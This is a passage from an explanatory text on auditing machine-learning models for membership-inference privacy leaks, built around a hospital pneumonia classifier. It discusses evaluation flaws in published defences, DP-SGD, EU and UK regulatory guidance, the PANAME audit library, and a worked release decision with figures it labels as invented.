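Many defences have no formal guarantee, only evidence that some attacks failed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) re-examined five of them, found that the original tests had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten, and identified three faults in those tests.

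The tests reported averages, which hide the risk to the most vulnerable records. Aerni and colleagues measured the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% on canaries that stood in for those records. Using canaries requires far fewer models than measuring each real record separately.

The tests also used weak attacks that were not adapted to the defence. An *adaptive* attack is designed for an attacker who knows how the defence works. RelaxLoss, one of the five defences, stops the losses on members from falling too low, which weakens the loss attack. But an attacker can also train reference models with RelaxLoss to learn what members and non-members look like under it. HAMP, another of the five, changes the model's reported confidence values but keeps the predicted label, so an attacker can ignore them and run a label-only attack that uses just the label.

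Finally, the tests compared the defences with an undefended model, or with DP-SGD with a small ε and poor accuracy. Aerni and colleagues instead tuned DP-SGD for high accuracy, using so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. None of the five defences offered a better combination of accuracy and privacy than this version of DP-SGD.

Clipping gradients and adding a little noise can protect unusual records well even when the proof gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. A developer who uses DP-SGD in this way has no more of a guarantee than with any other defence and should test it just as thoroughly. The blog post *Paper highlight* also recommends testing models trained with differential privacy, particularly when ε is very large.

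### Comparing defences for the hospital

The hospital can apply the same standard to its pneumonia classifier:

1. Set the accuracy it needs, including on rare diseases, and tune each option to reach it. Include DP-SGD among the options.
2. Train a new set of reference models for each defence, using that defence.
3. Choose an attack that targets the defence's weak point, such as a label-only attack on coarser outputs.
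4. Compare the most exposed patients and a set of canaries as well as the average TPR. Rescale each patient's scores before pooling them, because Jälkö and colleagues warn that one shared threshold can make the wrong defence look more private.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and audit all patients again, including those who were safe before.

The results might look like this, with invented figures:

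| Version | Diagnostic AUC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more | TPR on canaries at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 1.6% | 40 | 85% |
| More regularisation | 0.89 | 0.6% | 25 | 70% |
| More regularisation, rounded outputs | 0.89 | 0.4% | 24 | 68% |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 per patient | 0.86 | 0.2% | 0 | 2% |

Regularisation and rounding together remove three-quarters of the leak, as measured by average TPR. But the canaries show that a patient with a very unusual X-ray would be almost as exposed as before. Only DP-SGD protects that patient, and its diagnostic AUC is 0.03 lower than that of the best alternative.

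## Deciding whether to release the model

Training with differential privacy would protect the hospital's most exposed patients, but it would lower the pneumonia classifier's diagnostic AUC from 0.89 to 0.86. Whether the protection justifies that drop depends on facts that no attack can measure. The same TPR can be harmless for one model and unacceptable for another, so no single threshold suits every release.

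### What the TPR leaves out

The most important factor in the decision is what membership reveals about a person. According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) guide *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?*, an attack poses less risk if the model was trained on a large sample of the general population, but membership alone may be a serious breach of privacy if everyone in the training data had dementia or HIV. Many models fall between these cases, such as the ICO's example of a model that predicts when hospital patients will go home. A successful attack on it would not reveal anyone's records, but it would show that a person had been to one of the hospitals that supplied the data.

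The harm can also be indirect. *Synthèse des contributions* (2025) summarises 27 replies to a consultation by CNIL, France's data protection authority. One scenario in the replies is a model that recommends insurance contracts. An attacker who worked out which contract a customer had could infer that the customer has a particular illness from clauses that apply only to people with it.

The risk also depends on whom the attacker tests, because the attack's precision falls when few of those people are in the training data. If a model was trained on one clinic's patient records, an employer who tests job applicants from all over the country will get mostly false positives, but a neighbour who has seen someone walk into the clinic needs only weak evidence from the attack to infer that the person's record was used.

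How outsiders access the model determines which attacks are possible and whether the developer can notice them. If they query it through an online service, the ICO suggests that the developer watch for suspicious queries, limit the number of queries and block accounts. A developer who hands over the whole model loses most of this control, but under the ICO's guidance remains responsible for risks that arise from how clients deploy it. Support vector machines and nearest-neighbour models store some of their training records, which a recipient can read without an attack, so the ICO treats handing over such a model as a transfer of personal data.

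The last consideration is whether the developer can undo the release. Publishing a model's weights calls for a stricter criterion than offering the model through a website. If a much stronger attack appears, as LiRA did in 2021, a hospital can shut down its website in minutes, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded.

### Setting a threshold

One rule of thumb is to accept a model if the attack is right less than 60% of the time on equal numbers of members and non-members. But the model would pass even if an attack identified 3,900 of the hospital's 20,000 training patients with no false alarms, because the attack's accuracy would be 59.75%. The result also depends on which attack is used. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested would pass under the loss attack and fail under LiRA.

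A record-level criterion sets a limit for each patient instead, and the hospital can derive that limit from the harm it wants to prevent. Suppose it decides that no attack should raise the probability that a patient is a member from 1% to more than 10%. In odds, that is a change from 1:99 to 1:9, a factor of 11. When an attack flags someone, it multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, so the criterion is

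$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} \le 11$$

At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, the attack's true positive rate (TPR) for any patient may then be at most 1.1%. For a patient on whom the attack has an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at that FPR is about 22%, 20 times the limit.

What the factor of 11 means for privacy depends on the attacker's initial probability that a record was in the training data, assumed here to be 1%. An attacker who starts at 10% would end up at 55%. Testing at only one false positive rate (FPR) could also miss a higher ratio at a stricter threshold.

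Differential privacy limits the ratio of an attack's true positive rate to its false positive rate to e^ε at every threshold, apart from the small allowance δ. An ε of 2.4 or less per patient would therefore guarantee a factor of at most about 11. Only a guarantee of this kind can show that a model stays within the limit.

The hospital should write down its release criterion before it sees any results. Otherwise it will be tempted to choose a limit that the version it prefers happens to meet.

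### When a model counts as anonymous

In Europe, the tests also help to decide whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to the model. A model trained on personal data falls outside the GDPR if it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR, set out a test for this in Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024). A model counts as anonymous only if, for "any data subject", both the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model and the likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are "insignificant".

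Because the opinion refers to "any data subject", a low average success rate for the attack is a weak defence. If an attack does little better than chance overall but identifies 24 patients almost every time, the developer will struggle to argue that the likelihood is insignificant for those 24. This is an interpretation, because the opinion sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify how well a membership attack has to work before it counts against the model. It does list membership inference among the attacks that developers could test.

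Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They must take into account the cost and time of an attack, the extra information an attacker could get, and the possibility that people who aren't supposed to have access will get it. A public model may therefore need more testing than one that only employees can use. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. If the developer claims anonymity and its documents don't support the claim, the regulator can find that the developer failed its duty to demonstrate compliance.

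A developer can still release a model that fails the anonymity test, but the GDPR applies to it. The developer therefore needs a legal basis for sharing the model and has to inform the people whose data is involved and respect their rights. Health data is subject to further restrictions.

CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives a procedure for applying the opinion. A developer who trains on personal data must analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model, and in most cases should attack the model as part of that analysis. Signs that an attack is necessary include rare or duplicated records, many parameters for the amount of data, overfitting, training without differential privacy, and published attacks on similar models. One sign can be enough, and a model with none of them may still have memorised some of its training data.

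One of CNIL's examples is a model that predicts lung cancer risk from air pollution, medical history and where patients live. Some areas have few patients in the data, which makes those patients' records rare. An attacker could use the model's scores to learn whether these patients have lung cancer. CNIL considers the rare records sufficient reason to test the model with an attack, regardless of the other signs.

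CNIL recommends starting with easy attacks and moving to harder ones. Restricting access can lower the risk but may not make it insignificant, and contracts can supplement technical protection but not replace it. A developer whose model isn't anonymous may still be able to build it into a system that prevents extraction of personal data well enough that using the system falls outside the GDPR. To claim this, the developer must always test the complete system with attacks.

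In the UK, the ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) instead treats the tests as part of keeping personal data secure. Under it, anyone who trains a model and provides it to others should assess whether the model contains personal data or could reveal it under attack, and should keep up with new attacks and defences. *Information security and integrity*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists protection against membership inference as a control measure.

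### PANAME, a public audit library

Few hospitals have staff who can implement LiRA from a research paper. CNIL's *PANAME* (June 2025) announced a project to help with this. CNIL's partners were France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the government's digital regulation unit PEReN, and a privacy research project led by the computer science institute Inria. They had found that the research was scattered, that its code needed a lot of work before a company could use it, and that there was no common framework for privacy tests.

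CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies, laboratories and public bodies to try the library. CNIL asked applicants whether they could supply reference models and, if not, why not. It also noted that attacking a model can itself count as processing personal data. Participants had to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment, limit and log access, and avoid using the results to make decisions about individuals. A hospital that audits its own model should expect similar duties.

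According to Aubard (2026), in *PANAME*, the partners announced the first version on 7 December 2026 and CNIL put it online the next day. About thirty companies had tried it by then, as Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME, an open-source library* reports. The library divides an audit into five steps:

1. Connect to the model, either through queries alone or with access to its internals.
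2. Set up the datasets.
3. Run the attacks, which include membership inference, attribute inference and data reconstruction.
4. Calculate measures of risk.
5. Generate a report.

PANAME's partners warn that a negative result can't definitively rule out leaks. Standard software also leaves the hardest choices to the user. If the hospital takes its non-members from a new scanner, or skips the reference models because they take too long to train, PANAME can still produce a report that looks sound even though the test was flawed.

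### Who checks models in practice

In the UK, secure research environments let approved researchers analyse sensitive records without taking them away, and staff check whatever leaves. Checking a trained model is harder than checking a table of averages, because nobody can see a patient's data by looking at the weights. The GRAIMATTER project drew up recommendations for these checks in 2022. Related open-source software, SACRO-ML, lets researchers and staff run membership and attribute inference attacks on a model. It also includes versions of common model types that warn researchers about risky settings, such as allowing very few patients in a branch of a decision tree. The check takes place before the model leaves, while refusing release can still protect the people in the data.

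When several hospitals train a model together, one of them may face more risk than the others. Malpetti, Berchtold and colleagues (2026), in *FPLIER*, propose giving each hospital a veto. FPLIER is a *federated* method, meaning that the hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. The model summarises the activity of thousands of genes as a smaller number of patterns. The check works as follows:

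1. Before training, each hospital holds back about 10% of its patients.
2. After training, it uses the model to summarise each patient's gene activity and then to reconstruct the original measurements.
3. It compares how well this works for its training patients and for those it held back, and calculates an AUC.
4. If it considers the risk unacceptable, it can tell the coordinator, block the release and leave the project.

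The other hospitals can then retrain with more public data or fewer genes. In two simulated projects, both changes generally weakened the attack because they increased the number of training samples per gene. But in one of the projects, adding public data did little to weaken the attack on two of the four participants. A different random split of patients gave the same pattern. An average over the whole project could have hidden the risk to those two, which is a good reason to let each contributor test its own patients.

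The veto has weaknesses. Malpetti and colleagues leave each hospital to decide what counts as unacceptable, and the attack's AUC is an average, so it can miss exposed individuals. Small hospitals also get very uncertain results. The smallest participant had 83 samples, so it would hold back about eight. Even if the model leaked nothing, the attack's AUC could easily fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

Large AI developers publish the results of extraction tests more often than those of membership tests. Google's VaultGemma report, for example, gives the result of an extraction test alongside the model's formal privacy guarantee.

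### How much of a threat is membership inference?

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* argues that these attacks are a weak threat in realistic conditions and that developers who rely on them may sacrifice accuracy for nothing. The review sets four conditions for an effective attack and applies them to 13 published attacks, which researchers had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset:

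| Condition | How the review measures it | How many met it |
|---|---|---|
| The model isn't overfitted | Training accuracy is at most 10 points above test accuracy | 10 of the 37 tests with enough information |
| The model is good enough to use | Accuracy is within 5% of the best available | 12 of the 50 tests with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | Precision is at least 95% at a base rate of 10% | 16 of 61 tests |
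| The attack is affordable | It needs at most one extra model, a fairly simple decision rule and a moderate number of queries | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four. One came close on a dataset of handwritten digits, but it needed 50 extra models.

A further condition concerns how much of the population the training data covers. Suppose an attacker knows someone's age and postcode and wants to learn their diagnosis from a matching training record. Unless the data covers the whole population, the matching record could belong to somebody else. If it covers the whole population, everyone already knows the person is in it, so a membership attack reveals nothing new. The review calls this the membership paradox.

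It advises developers to check whether the training data could allow such a disclosure. If it couldn't, they should avoid defences that reduce accuracy. If it could, they should prevent overfitting and change the risky parts of the data, for example by training on a sample or replacing unusual values, rather than use differential privacy.

The concern about accuracy is fair. In medicine, even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, according to the review. An alarming average TPR is a poor reason to accept such a drop. The review's two lead researchers also have stronger evidence than the review itself. When they attacked well-trained CIFAR-10 models with LiRA, using thresholds from reference models, precision fell to 37% at a base rate of 10%.

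But the paradox concerns an attacker who wants to fill in a missing detail. It has little force when all the members share the same secret, as they do in SCORPIO's training data, where everyone had cancer. An attacker with a full set of someone's blood results is unlikely to confuse them with another person's, so detecting that person's membership would reveal their cancer, even though the data doesn't cover every cancer patient in the country. The review accepts that revealing membership in a sensitive dataset can itself violate privacy, but its advice gives this case too little weight.

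The survey also doesn't prove that the attacks would fail on better models, because most of the models that researchers chose to attack were overfitted or out of date. The cost condition is too strict for small models, since it counts any attack that trains two or more extra models as expensive. The hospital, for example, can train 128 copies of its classifier in less than a day. Some replies to CNIL's consultation also described attacks as potentially difficult and expensive, and suggested that only certain specialised researchers could carry them out. But none of the 27 replies came from someone in a technical security role, and Knolle and colleagues attacked two published X-ray models without training anything.

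The patient-level audit is the best reason not to dismiss the threat. It found a few patients whom an attacker could identify almost every time, and low average precision doesn't rule out such cases.

The tests are useful even when the attack itself would harm nobody. A successful attack shows that the model has retained something specific about individual records, and it can reveal duplicate patient records, wrong labels or a mistake in the privacy code before release. Developers can reasonably treat the result as a warning to investigate, and base how much accuracy they give up for privacy on the likely harm. The review covers only predictive models and leaves generative models, which can reproduce training data outright, to future work.

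### A decision for the hospital

Suppose the hospital is in the EU, and five partner hospitals want to use its pneumonia classifier. Two would prefer to have the weights so they can run it on their own computers. Before seeing the results, the hospital decides that any version it shares needs a diagnostic AUC of at least 0.85. Because it can't recall weights, it will share them only with a guarantee that no attack can multiply a patient's odds of membership by more than 11. For online access, which it can end at any time, it will accept some exposed patients if membership would tell the users almost nothing new.

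Membership in the training set reveals that someone had a chest X-ray at this hospital between 2018 and 2023. A radiologist at a partner hospital who wanted to test whether a patient was in the training set would already have that patient's X-ray, and usually a medical record that lists earlier hospital visits.

To the versions it has already compared, the hospital adds one trained with an ε of 2 per patient, which has a diagnostic AUC of 0.81. It also checks how many cases of pneumonia each version would miss in practice. The regularised version detects 88% of them and the version with an ε of 8 detects 86%, so the second would miss 20 more patients in every 1,000 with pneumonia. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones:

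| Option | Privacy result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share the weights of the regularised version | 25 patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more, and no guarantee | Reject |
| Share the weights of the version with ε = 8 | No patients that exposed, but the guarantee allows a factor of nearly 3,000 | Reject |
| Share the weights of the version with ε = 2 | The guarantee limits the factor to 7.4 | Reject, because the diagnostic AUC is too low |
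| Give online access to the regularised version, with rounded outputs | 24 patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more | Accept |
| Give online access to the version with ε = 8 | No patients that exposed | Keep in reserve |
| Withhold the model | No new risk from outside users | Reject, because the partners would lose a useful tool |

The hospital chooses online access to the regularised version. The choice is uncomfortable because 24 people carry most of the risk and none of them agreed to it. Deleting their records might just expose other people instead. But the information at stake is minor, the users probably have it already, and the alternative would miss more cases of pneumonia. If the partners later want to open the service to the public, this reasoning will no longer hold and the hospital will have to decide again.

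Suppose that every patient in the training data had HIV and that the test results were unchanged. A radiologist might start with a 1% probability that a patient was in the data. If the attack flagged one of the most exposed patients at an FPR of 0.1%, that probability would rise to about 69%, and the radiologist would probably have discovered an infection that the patient had chosen not to mention. The regularised version clearly fails the hospital's criterion for online access.

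The version with an ε of 8 protects patients much better, but its TPR of 2% on canaries suggests that an attacker's estimate of the probability that a very unusual patient was in the training data could still rise from 1% to about 17%. For a secret of this kind, the hospital would do better to keep the model for its own staff. It could then try to reach a useful accuracy at a lower ε, perhaps by training on public X-rays first.

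### The written record

Both the EDPB and CNIL expect developers to document this kind of decision. The file should include any impact assessment, the advice of the data protection officer, the attackers that the developer considered, the protective measures, and reports on who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It should also contain whatever the developer tells users about the remaining risk. For the pneumonia classifier, the hospital's summary might look like this:

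| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Five partner hospitals get online access for 12 months. The weights stay on the hospital's server. |
| Model | Regularised version, with probabilities rounded to whole percentages. |
| What membership reveals | A chest X-ray at this hospital between 2018 and 2023. |
| Attackers considered | A partner's radiologist with one X-ray or all of a patient's X-rays, and an employee who copies the weights. |
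| Tests | Online LiRA with 128 reference models, a label-only attack and canaries. The full report gives dates, settings, sample sizes and the names of the testers. |
| Results | TPR of 0.4% at an FPR of 0.1%; 24 patients with an attack AUC of 0.95 or more; TPR of 68% on canaries. |
| Legal status | The hospital does not claim that the model is anonymous and applies the GDPR to it. |
| Advice and disagreement | The data protection officer preferred the version with an ε of 8. The hospital disagreed because that version would miss more cases of pneumonia. |
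| Information for partners | The model may reveal that a few patients were in its training data. Partners may submit X-rays only for diagnosis. |
| Controls | Personal accounts, query logs and a limit of 200 X-rays a day for each partner. |
| Reasons to test again | Retraining, a new type of output, new users, or a published attack that works better than LiRA. |
| Reasons to end access | Evidence of an attack, a copy of the weights outside the hospital, or a test showing that users could learn something sensitive. |
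| Responsibility | The medical director approves the release, and the head of security can end access without asking first. |
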